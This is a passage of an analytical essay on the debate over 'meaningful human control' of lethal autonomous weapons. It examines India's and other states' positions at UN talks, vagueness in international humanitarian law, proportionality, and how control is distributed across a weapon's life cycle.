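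India mainly objected that uncertainty over the term might lead to varied interpretations of what it means and of the operational obligations it creates, "whether that is in terms of weapon design or deployment or use". With the Harpy, for example, a duty on design may require the manufacturer to fit a radio link so that someone can call the weapon off, a duty on deployment may require the commander to keep it away from towns, and a duty on use may require somebody to watch it for as long as it flies. A state could take one of these measures in good faith, and others could still accuse it of a breach because they had expected a different one. India therefore wanted the Group to "evolve a common interpretation" before it seriously considered including the term.

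It also asked what the "context" includes, and suggested the complexity of the environment, the type of mission, the characteristics of the target and the capabilities of the weapon as possible factors. Guiding principle (c) partly answers this by naming the operational context and the weapon's capabilities. But a list of factors does not determine how much weight each has. Nearby civilians are presumably a reason for closer control, while a fast-moving attack leaves less time for it. An officer who faces both at once cannot tell from the formula which should prevail.

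India ended by saying that it was "not entirely opposed to the term" and would keep examining whether to include it. If the term stayed, India wanted it moved to the part of the draft that covers obligations. The request makes sense, even from a state that fears uncertain obligations. India had asked what purpose the existing part served, and a fundamental term in a passage of unclear purpose could affect how people read the rest of the draft. If the term were placed among the obligations, the drafters would at least have to specify who must do what.

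### India's own reading

In India's interpretation, the term "does not imply continuous human involvement during system operation", and states should be able to satisfy it through prior decisions made during design, programming and mission planning.

The first half is not very controversial, because Article 36 had accepted since 2013 that a commander can control a shell that nobody steers. The second half could mean two different things. If mission planning is always required, an officer has to choose an area and a time for each attack, much as Article 36 wanted. If decisions at any one of the stages are enough, a well-written program would meet the requirement, and India would be in the position of Crootof's State Z. India did not say which it meant, though it was willing to discuss this further. All parties to the debate face the question of whether early decisions can be enough. India's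 defence minister, Rajnath Singh, had reportedly set a stricter standard at home in 2019, which Human Rights Watch quotes: "the final attack decisions should be made by humans in the military".

India's definition of the weapons makes its reading of the term almost unavoidable. India's *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), a working paper dated 16 May, counts a weapon as fully autonomous only if people are out of the loop for all three functions of identifying, selecting and engaging a target. India had explained in March that a weapon falls outside that category if a human takes part in or supervises even one of these functions. Since a fully autonomous weapon in this sense operates with nobody supervising it, a requirement of continuous human involvement would ban every such weapon. Any human control over these weapons has to come from earlier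 decisions.

The definition also limits how many weapons the uncertain obligations could affect. India wanted to regulate only weapons designed for use against humans, and to exclude uncrewed vehicles and weapons already in use with a human in or on the loop. Phalanx would be exempt because it shoots at missiles and a crew monitors it. The Harpy would apparently be exempt too because it attacks radars, even though there are often people inside them.

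### Duties on use but not on design

In March 2025 several delegations wanted the draft to cover "development and use" rather than use alone. India refused, arguing that IHL regulates the conduct of armed conflict and that applying its obligations to design and development exceeds its scope. India also argued that legal uncertainty at that stage would stigmatise technology, stall innovation and hamper research. It accepted that existing international law applies to a weapon's entire life cycle, but did not want the new instrument to add duties before the weapon is in use.

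Pradhan (2025), in *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, an issue brief from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, supports the distinction with an analogy. The CCW bans blinding laser weapons because of what they do to people's eyes, but it does not ban lasers or smart optics. The analogy is sound but limited, because the CCW's protocol covers lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. A state therefore cannot apply it without looking at the design. India itself treats lethality as a matter of both design and use.

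Refusing duties on design while counting design decisions towards compliance creates a tension, though not a contradiction. A shipping company must keep its passengers safe at sea and does much of that work in the shipyard, but an inspector judging whether it has done enough must be able to ask about the shipyard. In the working paper, India left testing standards, fail-safe mechanisms and periodic technical reviews to voluntary adoption, and wanted each state to implement the rules in accordance with its national policies. Other governments would have few ways to check the decisions on which, by India's reading, compliance may rest. National implementation could also bring back the varied interpretations that India had complained about, unless the common meaning was fairly detailed.

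### The vote in the General Assembly

In December 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, with 152 states in favour. According to the Carnegie Endowment, India and Russia were among the few states that voted against it, while the United States voted for it. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of states and others in a report, so the vote was not a test of attitudes to meaningful human control. India later submitted its views for the report.

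India held that the Group is the right forum and that parallel processes could produce separate sets of rules. This position follows from its objection to the phrase, because a second forum could well interpret the same words differently. Keeping the talks in the Group also protects India's influence, because India can withhold its consent there, whereas the General Assembly decides by majority.

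India's concern has persisted. NDTV reports that India's speaker at a UN session on military AI warned of a "real risk of fragmentation" from the growing number of parallel tracks. When the Group opened its last session on 31 August 2026, Brazil spoke for 39 parties, including Pakistan, that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. India was not among them, but this is weak evidence that it opposed the draft, since Britain was not among them either and welcomed the development of the text.

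### How Indian analysts explain the position

Indian analysts mostly explain the government's caution by its security interests. *Command and Ctrl* (2016), a brief from the Observer Research Foundation, a Delhi think tank, describes India as hedging. By urging deliberation, India could try to preserve its conventional superiority in the region until it had autonomous weapons itself. The think tank doubted that this would work for long, because Pakistan could probably obtain such weapons from China. Commentary in The Wire argues that Pakistan wants a ban because autonomous weapons expand the scope for conventional war, and Pakistan would rather keep the threshold for nuclear conflict low, or make it look low.

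Pradhan names Pakistan's nuclear arsenal and China's military modernisation as India's reasons for keeping full technological flexibility. Trisha Ray, who calls the Indian stance "ambivalent by design", adds that strict rules on autonomous weapons could also restrict technologies such as computer vision that a young AI industry needs. Ray also cites deaths in India's Border Security Force, which lost 491 members in combat and 529 to suicide between 2001 and 2016.

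The Carnegie Endowment notes that autonomous weapons could be useful to India along remote and rugged borders and can keep working in "information-denied environments". If an enemy jams the radio link, a weapon that needs a supervisor has to stop or turn back, while one that relies on decisions made earlier can carry on. A state planning for such uses has good reason to resist a duty of continuous human involvement, however clearly it is worded.

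None of this shows that the legal argument is insincere. The government openly says that states have "differing security realities" and that rules must take account of them. Analysts who sympathise with India's interests do not always share its dislike of the phrase. The Observer Research Foundation wanted states to negotiate a comprehensive definition of meaningful human control, and the Takshashila Institution's *A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS* (2025) urges India to propose a definition that emphasises human control. Pradhan lists India among the states that stress meaningful human control, which is hard to reconcile with India's request two months earlier to delete "human control" from the draft.

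### Where India and the United States part

By 2025 India and the United States were making much the same case. Both preferred "judgement" to "control", wanted the Group to deal only with lethal weapons, and warned that states would interpret the combined formula in different ways. India's complaint about "clubbing" in September closely resembles the American complaint in May about a "single package".

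India and the United States differ over what should happen next. The United States wanted existing legal duties spelled out in place of the package, and by March 2026 it refused the term "human control" altogether. India was open to the chair's formula if the Group could agree on its meaning. India also supports a prohibition on using fully autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL, and favours binding treaties in principle, though not yet. Its early speeches raised the technology gap between it and countries such as the United States, a concern with no real counterpart in the American statements.

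India's condition is easier to meet in principle than the American one, because a definition could satisfy it. India could accept a definition under which earlier decisions were enough. A definition that required an operator to be able to stop the weapon at any time would also remove the uncertainty, but it would conflict with the reading India has already given.

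## The reply that law can work with an open term

India wanted states to agree on what human control means before they put the term in a treaty. Defenders of the phrase would put it in a treaty first. They think states can agree now that a weapon needs more than token human control, and settle later how much more.

In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for the April 2016 expert meeting, Roff and Moyes (2016) argued that the phrase was open on purpose, because openness helps states talk and agree. They complained that diplomats fixate on the word "meaningful" instead of defining the control it stands for. They also conceded that the definition would be a political choice, and that states would favour different definitions depending on their interests.

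So far this might justify the phrase only as a heading for talks. The case for putting it into law rests on a weakness in the US alternative, which is to spell out the duties that IHL already contains. Many of those duties apply to each "attack", a flexible term that Article 36 feared states would stretch to cover whole operations. Roff and Moyes thought that a promise of legal compliance alone could therefore mean little. They wanted human control at the tactical level, where officers plan particular strikes, so that a general's orders for a campaign would not count as control. They found support in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

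Crootof defends imprecision by arguing that states negotiating a treaty will often accept a vague principle, such as everyone's right to life, more readily than a precise one, and can argue later about what it means for abortion or capital punishment. A flexible term also suits law on new technology, because it can rule out the extremes immediately and still apply to machines that nobody has built yet.

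The "floor" in the title of Crootof's article is the existing duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions, not the phrase "meaningful human control". Crootof would reject any reading of the phrase that put soldiers or civilians at greater risk for the sake of more control. For example, a commander may have to choose between a bomber with a pilot on board, who can exercise more control, and a precision-guided missile, which may well kill fewer bystanders.

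Article 36 argued in May 2025 that the chair's draft already gave content to an open term. According to Varella, the group said that the draft specified what its "overarching shorthand" should cover rather than imposing it as a blanket obligation. The United States replied that a shorthand would confuse the debate.

### Four complaints that the word "vague" covers

American courts can strike down a law as unconstitutional under the "void for vagueness" doctrine. In *Vagueness in law and language*, Waldron (1994) examined the several problems of meaning that lawyers associate with this doctrine. The objections to meaningful human control also raise several problems, and a reply to one may not answer the others.

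| Complaint | How it applies to the phrase | The United States | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear boundary | Nobody can say after how many hours a Harpy's search escapes human control | Hardly; its own word "appropriate" has no sharp boundary either | Yes; it said that "control" and "judgement" are hard to quantify |
| Several meanings | Control may mean approving each strike, holding a veto or writing a good program | Yes; this has been its main complaint since 2018 | Yes; it feared varied interpretations of what states must do |
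| Excessive generality | The same words cover a ship's gun, a loitering munition and a cyber weapon | Yes; it wants specific measures for specific duties | Partly; it asked which factors make up the "context" |
| No agreed way to decide cases | Two states disagree about a weapon and nobody can rule on it | Partly; it warned that each state would follow its own policies | Partly; it wanted a common interpretation, but national implementation |

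Numbers can make a boundary more precise, a definition can remove a double meaning, and a list of measures can make a general duty specific. But only a court or another body with authority can settle a dispute about a particular weapon, and neither government seems eager to have such a body.

The problem of several meanings is worse than the usual examples suggest. Kakko (2022), in *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept*, reproduces a chart of the wording used at the Group's talks in 2018. A delegate could combine its four verbs, six qualifiers and eight nouns into 192 phrases, including "ensuring meaningful human control" and "preserving sufficient human validation". Kakko considers such terms essentially the same because they all refer to the human role. That seems too generous, because a person can validate a computer's suggestion by pressing "yes", which Kakko elsewhere says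 does not amount to meaningful control.

### Rules and standards

A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes in advance what people must do, while a standard, such as a ban on careless driving, leaves it to judgement in each case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* uses these examples to explain why traffic law needs both. Drivers can be careless in so many ways that no single measurement would catch them all. Where a measurement does work, lawmakers can turn that part of the standard into a rule, such as a minimum tread depth for tyres, and keep the standard for everything else.

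A 30-minute limit on searches for targets would be easy to apply, but it would allow a 29-minute search over a crowded market and forbid a 31-minute search over an empty sea. A standard such as meaningful human control could forbid the first search and allow the second. But it would also make it easier for a government that wanted to search over the market to persuade itself that its control was good enough.

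Someone may have to decide what even an ordinary word covers. The British Parliament had made it an offence to use a "vehicle" on a road without pneumatic tyres. Lawrence Burr towed a chicken coop on iron wheels, and the magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they did not think a chicken coop was a vehicle. The appeal court ruled in 1951 that the coop was one, because the law was meant to protect road surfaces and iron wheels damage them whatever they carry.

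Legal philosophers disagree about what courts do in such cases. Ronald Dworkin thought there is virtually always a right answer for the judge to find, while H.L.A. Hart thought the law sometimes doesn't settle the case and leaves the judge a choice. Either way, the court's ruling settled the question of chicken coops for everyone else in England. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have no appeal court, so if Hart was right, each government would have the choice that English law left to judges.

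### "Excessive" harm and "feasible" precautions

IHL uses standards for some of its most important duties. In Additional Protocol I, proportionality depends on whether civilian harm is "excessive", and the duty of precautions depends on what is "feasible". The Protocol sets no numerical threshold for either term.

The CCW's 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Most of the words in this definition are about as open as "feasible", but they still direct a commander to the situation at the time and rule out demanding the impossible. *Principle of precautions*, a page by NATO's cyber defence centre, the CCDCOE, adds that the duty concerns conduct, not results. A commander who takes every practicable precaution has complied even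 if civilians die.

"Excessive" is harder, because it requires comparing civilian harm with military advantage, and the two have no common unit. In 2000 a committee at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) considered this problem when it reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. It said that an army may not bomb a refugee camp merely because people there are knitting socks for soldiers, and that a farmer ploughing nearby does not make an ammunition dump immune from attack. For cases between these extremes, the committee doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would assign the same values to civilian lives and military advantage, or that commanders from different armies would always agree. It proposed the judgement of a "reasonable military commander" as the test.

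Suppose an enemy rocket launcher stands in a courtyard beside a block of flats and fires at a town every night. Planners expect the bomb they have ready to destroy the launcher and kill six residents. Commander A has seen what the rockets do to the town and thinks six deaths would not be excessive. Commander B thinks they would be excessive, because he expects the enemy to replace the launcher within a week. Both commanders are experienced and honest, and they have the same information.

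The law can do a lot without settling this disagreement. Neither commander would attack if two hundred people were sheltering in the building. Both must look for feasible precautions. If a smaller bomb would be enough, or if most residents leave at dusk, the expected deaths may fall to one and Commander B may agree to the strike. If Commander A attacks without reducing the expected deaths, an investigator can ask what A knew, what alternatives A considered and whether a reasonable commander could have reached the same view. A might pass this test, but a commander who never asked whether anybody lived in the flats would fail it, and the investigator would not need to know the exact number at which harm becomes excessive.

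The law may also include a rule for commanders who are in doubt. A report for Chatham House, a London think tank, described "excessive" as "a wide but not indeterminate standard" and allowed commanders a fairly broad margin of judgement if they assess an attack reasonably and in good faith. Writing for Just Security, the legal scholar Adil Haque replied that granting commanders this margin does not settle how they should use it. Haque argues that they must hold back in borderline cases, and cites the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, which gives priority to civilians' interests when there is reason to hesitate.

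Haque's best argument compares doubt about whether people are civilians with doubt about whether civilian deaths would be excessive. Attackers who seriously doubt whether the people near a target are civilians must presume that they are. It would be odd to forbid that attack, which may kill no civilians, and yet, because nobody is sure how many deaths are excessive, permit one that will certainly kill several. On this view Commander A should wait. A treaty on autonomous weapons could adopt a similar default, that nobody may launch a weapon while seriously doubting whether the control over it is sufficient. The boundary would still be unclear, but states could not exploit that uncertainty so easily.

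### How far the comparison holds

The comparison with proportionality is less reassuring because experts disagree about how much civilian harm is proportionate. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* describes how Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues gave two military scenarios to 289 academics who study the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public, and asked how much harm to civilians would be legitimate. In *Unreliable Protection* (2020), they report that the academics and officers, unlike the public, responded well to the relevant factors, but that neither group of experts came reasonably close to agreeing among themselves. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did.

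A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality* (2022), concludes that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. So even after more than forty years of practice with the treaty rule, Commanders A and B may be much further apart than the committee at the ICTY hoped. Critics of meaningful human control can reasonably ask why anyone would want another standard like this. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute drew the more constructive lesson that the law should concentrate on the process before an attack and the investigation after it. The law also mattered most at these two stages in the rocket launcher example.

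Armies have written manuals on both older terms, and international judges have applied them. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Precautions in Attack (Rules 15–21)*, include the duty to take all feasible precautions in the ICRC's list of customary rules, based on what states do. No weapons treaty contains the phrase "meaningful human control", so soldiers and judges have not had the same opportunity to work out what it requires.

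This is a good reason to expect trouble in the early years, but it cannot be decisive, because every treaty term starts out new. The precautions in Article 57 also worried some governments at first. Switzerland initially accepted the main ones only as duties of commanders at battalion level and above, and dropped that reservation decades later. A speaker at a roundtable of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021) noted that Israel and the United States are not parties to the Protocol and that states still disagree about the exact scope of the customary duty.

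A more serious difficulty is that Commanders A and B are applying the same test. Both compare expected civilian harm with anticipated military advantage, and they disagree about the result. Crootof's States X, Y and Z are applying three different tests, because they think that control requires approval, a veto or only programming, respectively. Proportionality therefore shows that law can work with a term whose boundary is unclear, but it is weaker evidence that law can work with a term that has several meanings.

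But proportionality has its own ambiguities. The committee at the ICTY listed some questions that remained open even for people who accepted the principle, including what to count on each side, over what time and area to measure it, and how much danger a commander must expose troops to in order to spare civilians. Haque mentions another dispute, over whether civilians forced by the enemy to act as human shields count at all. Two armies could agree on every fact and still apply different tests. The law has not collapsed as a result, but it is harder to apply. In a report on proportionality, the ICRC writes that doubts arise regularly about whether particular attacks met the principle's conditions.

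Crootof draws a closer comparison with IHL's two general limits on weapons themselves, which forbid weapons that are by nature indiscriminate and weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. Both limits clearly exclude some weapons but leave room for honest disagreement about others. For example, campaigners argued that anti-personnel landmines were already illegal because they were inherently indiscriminate. The United States replied that this was not true of "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves after a time.

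The general rule did not resolve that dispute. Most states later joined a separate 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, including smart ones, but the United States did not. The landmine case supports the view that an open principle can help lead to specific rules. It also suggests that a determined state will interpret the principle in its own favour until those rules are adopted, and perhaps afterwards.

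### How a treaty term gains content

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out how to interpret a treaty, so lawyers do not have to guess what a term means from the term alone. The United States and India have not ratified the convention, but international courts treat its rules on interpretation as customary law.

Article 31 requires interpreters to read a treaty in good faith and give its words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the rest of the text, the preamble and any annexes. Interpreters must also consider later agreements between the parties, later practice that shows what the parties agree the term means, and other relevant rules of international law. If the parties intended a special meaning, that meaning applies. Article 32 allows interpreters to consult the negotiating record to confirm their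 reading, or to find the meaning if Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure or produces an absurd result.

These steps could remove much of the disagreement between States X, Y and Z if the treaty also imposed other duties on users, such as limiting the area and duration of an attack and understanding what else is in the area. State X could then hardly maintain that a person must approve every action, because a limit on how long a weapon may act alone has little point if it may never act alone. State Z could hardly maintain that good programming is enough, because a programmer does not know where an officer will launch the weapon years later. State Y's veto would still be open to argument. The ordinary meaning of "meaningful" would also exclude an operator who approves targets without any idea of what they are.

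Appealing to the law's purpose would help less. In *Indeterminacy in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2019), Haque suggests that this purpose can reduce uncertainty about the law's terms, but acknowledges deep disagreement over what it is. One view is that the law balances humanity against military necessity. Haque thinks its purpose is simply to protect people and objects as far as practically possible. An interpreter who holds the first view might accept looser control over a weapon for the military advantage of speed, while one who agrees with Haque would give that advantage less weight.

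The negotiating record might even make the phrase harder to interpret. Interpreters usually consult it to find the meaning the parties shared, but here they would find more than ten years of speeches in which governments gave the same words different meanings. Practice after the treaty is more promising. Crootof expects states to make the phrase concrete by applying it in their legal reviews of new weapons. However, governments rarely publish these reviews, and under Article 31 practice settles the meaning only if it shows that the parties agree.

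### Why a crime needs a sharper definition than a duty

Governments can discuss an unclear duty, ask each other for explanations and correct their practice. An officer on trial for a war crime can no longer do so, and may go to prison. Article 22 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, therefore requires that the conduct was a crime when it took place. Judges must interpret the definition of a crime strictly, may not extend it by analogy, and must resolve any ambiguity in favour of the accused.

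Proportionality shows how an open duty and a narrower crime can coexist. Additional Protocol I forbids attacks that "may be expected" to cause excessive civilian harm. Under the Rome Statute, an attacker commits a crime only by intentionally launching an attack knowing that the harm would be "clearly excessive" in relation to the overall military advantage. If Commander B is right about the rocket launcher, Commander A's attack breaches the Protocol. But A would still be very hard to convict, because reasonable commanders disagree about the case, so the harm is not clearly excessive.

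States could treat human control the same way, accepting a broad duty themselves and, if they wanted, creating a much narrower crime for individuals. Nasu (2025), in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, sees a similar split across the law of war, between the law that forces apply during operations and the law that courts apply when they prosecute people or award reparations. Nasu regards this divergence as a fundamental problem. Separating the duty from the crime therefore has drawbacks, and soldiers may come to treat the criminal threshold as the one that matters.

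The separation may also be incomplete. The CCW's amended protocol on landmines requires states to punish people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of it. If a protocol on autonomous weapons copied this provision, prosecutors might rely on "meaningful human control" in national courts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some legal systems apply vague criminal laws only in clear cases. Under that approach, courts might convict an officer who approved strikes blindly but hardly anyone else.

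Human Rights Watch, a supporter of the standard, argued that requiring meaningful human control would close the "accountability gap", the possibility that nobody would be liable for an apparent war crime by an autonomous weapon. Crootof disagrees. A trained officer may make an informed decision to launch a well-tested weapon that then does something nobody predicted and kills civilians. The officer had control but did not act wilfully, and on Crootof's account international criminal law requires wilful action. Crootof would fill the gap with "war torts", a system that makes states pay compensation for serious violations.

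### What other governments said in May 2025

In Varella's record of the online meeting of 28 May 2025, most of the states that commented on "context-appropriate human judgement and control" supported it. Austria and Belgium would have preferred a stronger text with the word "meaningful". Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the term.

Austria replied to the United States that a new technology with new problems justifies a new concept. States had created new law for such problems before, for instance when they adopted a separate treaty in response to the humanitarian effects of cluster bombs. Austria also said the concept was fairly close to existing law, under which attackers are already expected to keep some control over an attack in progress. It cited Article 57(2) of Additional Protocol I and Rule 19 in the ICRC's list of customary rules. Under both, attackers must call off or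 pause an attack once they can see that they would be hitting something other than a military objective, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The United States rejected this reading.

Austria's precedent is a good answer to the complaint that the term is new, but a weaker answer to the complaint that it is unclear. The treaty on cluster munitions defines the weapons it bans in technical detail, including the number and weight of the explosive submunitions.

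Britain and Australia defended the term more cautiously, and neither regarded human control as a separate requirement of IHL. Britain considered control essential for complying with the law because people must be able to make informed judgements about a weapon's use and control its effects, and both require taking the context into account. Australia supported the wording as a compromise and agreed with the United States that control is a means to comply with IHL.

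How precise the phrase has to be depends on whether control is a means of complying with existing law or a separate duty. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, had already described two schools of thought. One school treats control as a principle of design and use that helps people comply with existing law. On this view an open term does little harm, because control is sufficient if it enables users to meet their other duties. The other school treats control as an additional requirement, so a weapon could satisfy every existing rule and still be illegal. A government facing that requirement has a much stronger claim to know exactly what it requires. The British and Australian position therefore makes the phrase easier to accept, but it also raises the American question of why states should not just write down the other duties.

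Brazil considered the term an elegant way to say that the necessary control varies with the weapon, its surroundings and its mission. It agreed with the United States that delegations understood control and judgement differently, and concluded that the delegations should clarify what they meant. This is a fair response to anyone who assumes that the current disagreement over meaning is permanent, but it works less well in a body where one delegation can block the clarification.

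The United States proposed spelling out the existing rules in detail. Mexico thought it more useful to agree on specific rules for the new technology than to impose a common understanding of the existing ones. It argued that states may disagree about the existing rules too, because autonomous weapons raise fundamental questions about how to apply them. Like Roff and Moyes, Mexico doubted that existing law offers a settled alternative to "meaningful human control".

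Russia called the term subjective, open to different interpretations and without any general relation to international law. But it accepted that people can exercise control by limiting a weapon's targets, duration, area and scale, by intervening in time and by deactivating it. It also wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. This would itself produce varied interpretations, which weakens Russia's objection to them.

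South Korea's objection is harder to dismiss because it wanted new rules. It argued that rules must be clearly defined to be effective, and it shared the American concern that the terms under discussion caused confusion because they had so many interpretations. It was willing to keep the phrase if the text explained it, but preferred to discuss actual measures. Its position is close to Article 36's, though the two disagree about whether the phrase is worth having as shorthand.

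### Control in name only

A loose term could also permit practices that it ought to exclude. Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a clear definition the phrase might become an "empty platitude" that appears to resolve the problem of autonomy but leads to bad policy. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2024), a training and research institute, told the Group in March 2024 that states might resort to "nominal human control", with oversight that is "meaningful" or "appropriate" only in name. The human role would then make a weapon look lawful without serving as a safeguard.

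Human control could plausibly become nominal, because people tend to defer to a machine's suggestions. The GCSP cited research indicating that they do so more as the system becomes more autonomous. A ministry could put an officer in front of a screen and allow ten seconds to approve each target. On paper, a human would have decided on every strike. The GCSP also said that current wars had already provided evidence of nominal control and its "devastating effects", but its short statement gave no cases, so it does not establish how common the practice is.

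In May 2025, Human Rights Watch raised the related problem that the value of a stop switch depends on how much time the operator has to use it, and the value of limits set before a mission depends on how far in advance they are set. It also objected to letting the context determine the level of control, arguing that the available control should determine whether a context is suitable for the weapon at all. Under a "context-appropriate" standard, a government might conclude that cities require less control because an officer cannot follow what a weapon does there, when the sensible conclusion is to keep the weapon out of cities.

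Rejecting the phrase would not prevent any of this. The ministry could install the same screen under existing law and point out that a human approves every target. If the phrase were in a treaty, other states could at least argue that ten seconds of approval is not meaningful, and the ordinary meaning of the word would support them. But the ministry could also cite the treaty as proof that its procedure has international approval. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what else the treaty requires. The GCSP wanted it to specify that the person understands the context and has the mental and physical capacity to question what the system suggests. The GCSP also asked states to consider how they would verify compliance, which may be harder because the logs of how long an officer looked at each target belong to the government whose conduct is in question.

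## Which stages of a weapon's life the standard must cover

When an officer has ten seconds to approve a target, other people have set that time limit and decided, perhaps years earlier, what the screen would show and how the software would find targets. The United States and India object that "meaningful human control" draws attention to the officer and away from everyone else. Whether this objection matters depends on how much the earlier decisions can settle and on what nobody can know until the attack takes place.

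### One loitering munition from research to review

A hypothetical loitering munition hunts tanks. It flies over an area for up to two hours, listens for heavy engines, uses radar to check the shape of whatever it hears, and dives into anything that resembles a tank. It has no camera or radio link. Wood (2026), who writes on the ethics of autonomous weapons, discusses a similar imaginary weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from heavy construction or farm machinery.

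By the time a crew launches the munition, many people have already influenced what it will hit.

| Stage | Who decides | What they fix | What is hard to change later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Scientists and the officials who fund them | Which sensors and recognition methods exist | Engineers cannot use a method that nobody developed |
| Design | The manufacturer's engineers, working to the ministry's requirements | Sensors, training data, flight time, and whether there is a radio link | Without a link, nobody can call back a munition in flight |
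| Testing | Test engineers, and the lawyers who carry out the legal review | What the army knows about the weapon's mistakes | Users will not know how it behaves in conditions that nobody tested |
| Acquisition | Senior defence officials | Whether to buy the weapon, how many, and for what purposes | The army has to fight with the weapons it bought |
| Fielding | Staff who write manuals and train crews | The limits and habits that crews bring to a war | Crews have little time to retrain once fighting starts |
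| Mission planning | The commander, with intelligence officers and a legal adviser | The area, the hours, the type of target and the acceptable risk to civilians | After launch, this munition follows the plan even if the plan is out of date |
| Launch | The commander who gives the order and the crew who carry it out | That the attack goes ahead on the information available now | Everything, because this munition has no link |
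| Review | Investigators, commanders and engineers | Whether to change the software, the manual or the limits | The harm, and any gaps in the data that the munition recorded |

Suppose the testers discover that the munition mistakes some farm machinery for tanks. The manual therefore tells crews to use it over farmland only at night, when farmers are expected to be asleep, a precaution that Wood also suggests. One night in August, the munition destroys a combine harvester and kills the driver. Farmers there harvest at night if they expect rain the next day, but the planners had not seen this because they last watched the fields in June.

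A camera or a better manual might have prevented this death. The crew followed the manual and could not see the field, so a standard that applied only to them would not cover most of what went wrong. But the engineers could not have known about the harvest. Only someone who checked the fields again that week, or that night, could have discovered it.

### The case for looking at the whole life cycle

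In 2018 the United States adopted the Group chair's four points of human involvement, or "touch points". That year the Dutch researcher Merel Ekelhof made the most detailed case for looking beyond the person who fires. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof 2018) draws on interviews and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners to describe how NATO chooses what to attack.

NATO's targeting process has six phases. Before it starts, the alliance's governing council approves broad sets of targets. The commander turns the council's political aims into military tasks. Staff then research, check and rank possible targets before anyone matches a weapon to a target. Ekelhof suggests that intelligence personnel do roughly 85 to 90% of targeting. Much of the decision about what to hit therefore comes before anyone has chosen a weapon to control.

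On the ICRC's blog, Ekelhof applied this to an F-16 pilot who bombs a military compound with satellite-guided bombs. Planners approved the target before take-off, and cloud and heavy rain hide it from the pilot. The pilot flies to a point from which the bomb can reach the target, the bomb's computer suggests when to release it, and the pilot presses a switch. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the target or carry out a legal analysis at any stage, although most people would assume that a pilot has more control over a bomb than anyone has over a loitering munition. Ekelhof concludes that control is "distributed" among many people, and that states should ask how the military organisation as a whole ensures control.

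The example shows that the person who releases a weapon need not be the one who judges the target, but not that this judgment can be skipped. People at headquarters had examined that compound, estimated the harm to civilians and chosen where the bomb should land, whereas nobody had examined the combine harvester. The bomb also could not switch to another building.

CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations, supported the same view with evidence from recent wars. It found that about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification. In May 2011, for example, soldiers in Kunar Province saw four figures who seemed to be digging on a ridge, near a position from which the enemy had attacked them before. The figures were cutting grass for their animals with sickles, but one seemed to the soldiers to have a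 weapon slung over the back. The commander approved an attack, which killed one girl and wounded four others.

A person had approved that attack on the spot and still got it wrong. According to CNA, leaving fewer decisions to be made during an operation worked better. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan put more effort into learning what normal civilian life looked like in an area before an operation. Planners also placed snipers in advance so that troops would have less need for artillery or bombs. Civilian casualties fell over time, with no apparent harm to the missions. CNA recommended that states shift their focus from human control to preventing mistaken attacks.

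CNA also found that drones in Afghanistan caused incidents with civilian casualties at ten times the rate of manned aircraft, even though drones have good cameras, precise weapons and a remote crew with time to watch. CNA attributed this to a complicated chain of command and poor sharing of information, and limited the finding to the period and setting it studied.

In another of CNA's cases, however, late judgement limited the harm. In February 2010 a drone crew in Uruzgan followed a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours. Analysts watching the video reported that children were present, but the crew did not tell the ground troops who were deciding whether to attack. Helicopters fired on the vehicles and caused 23 civilian casualties. The pilots stopped the attack when they saw people running away in bright clothing, which suggested that they were women. The imaginary tank hunter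 would have continued attacking because it has no camera.

The improvements in Afghanistan also came from planning done hours or days before an attack, in the place where it would happen. They are good evidence that mission planning can provide control, but much weaker evidence that decisions made in a design office several years earlier can.

Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar at the US Naval War College, writes in Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* that control is a series of judgements by developers, commanders and operators. Developers who train a system on unrepresentative data may cause it to misidentify targets systematically, and no operator can correct that in a few seconds. Trabucco thinks operators have in some ways the least control of anyone, because they get tired and distracted and may not keep up with the machine.

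In an earlier essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Trabucco gives an example of how design affects the final decision. A screen can emphasise the 95% chance that a target is an enemy or the 5% chance that it is not, and the operator may decide differently even though the facts are the same. The designer's choice of display can therefore influence every later approval, including those by officers who believe they are deciding independently.

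### Whether earlier decisions can be enough

Human Rights Watch accepts that people do not need absolute control over a weapon. But in the consultation of 28 May 2025 it argued that people must exercise control "at the time of attack, not long before". Its main reason was that proportionality depends on the expected civilian harm and the military advantage, and both can change quickly.

Planners using the tank hunter may judge that destroying a tank in an open field justifies a small risk to a farmhouse 300 metres away. An hour later, the tank may be parked against the farmhouse while a family is inside the house. Or the tank may have broken down and been abandoned by its crew, so destroying it would gain very little. The munition would attack in both cases, because the target still looks like a tank and is inside the permitted area.

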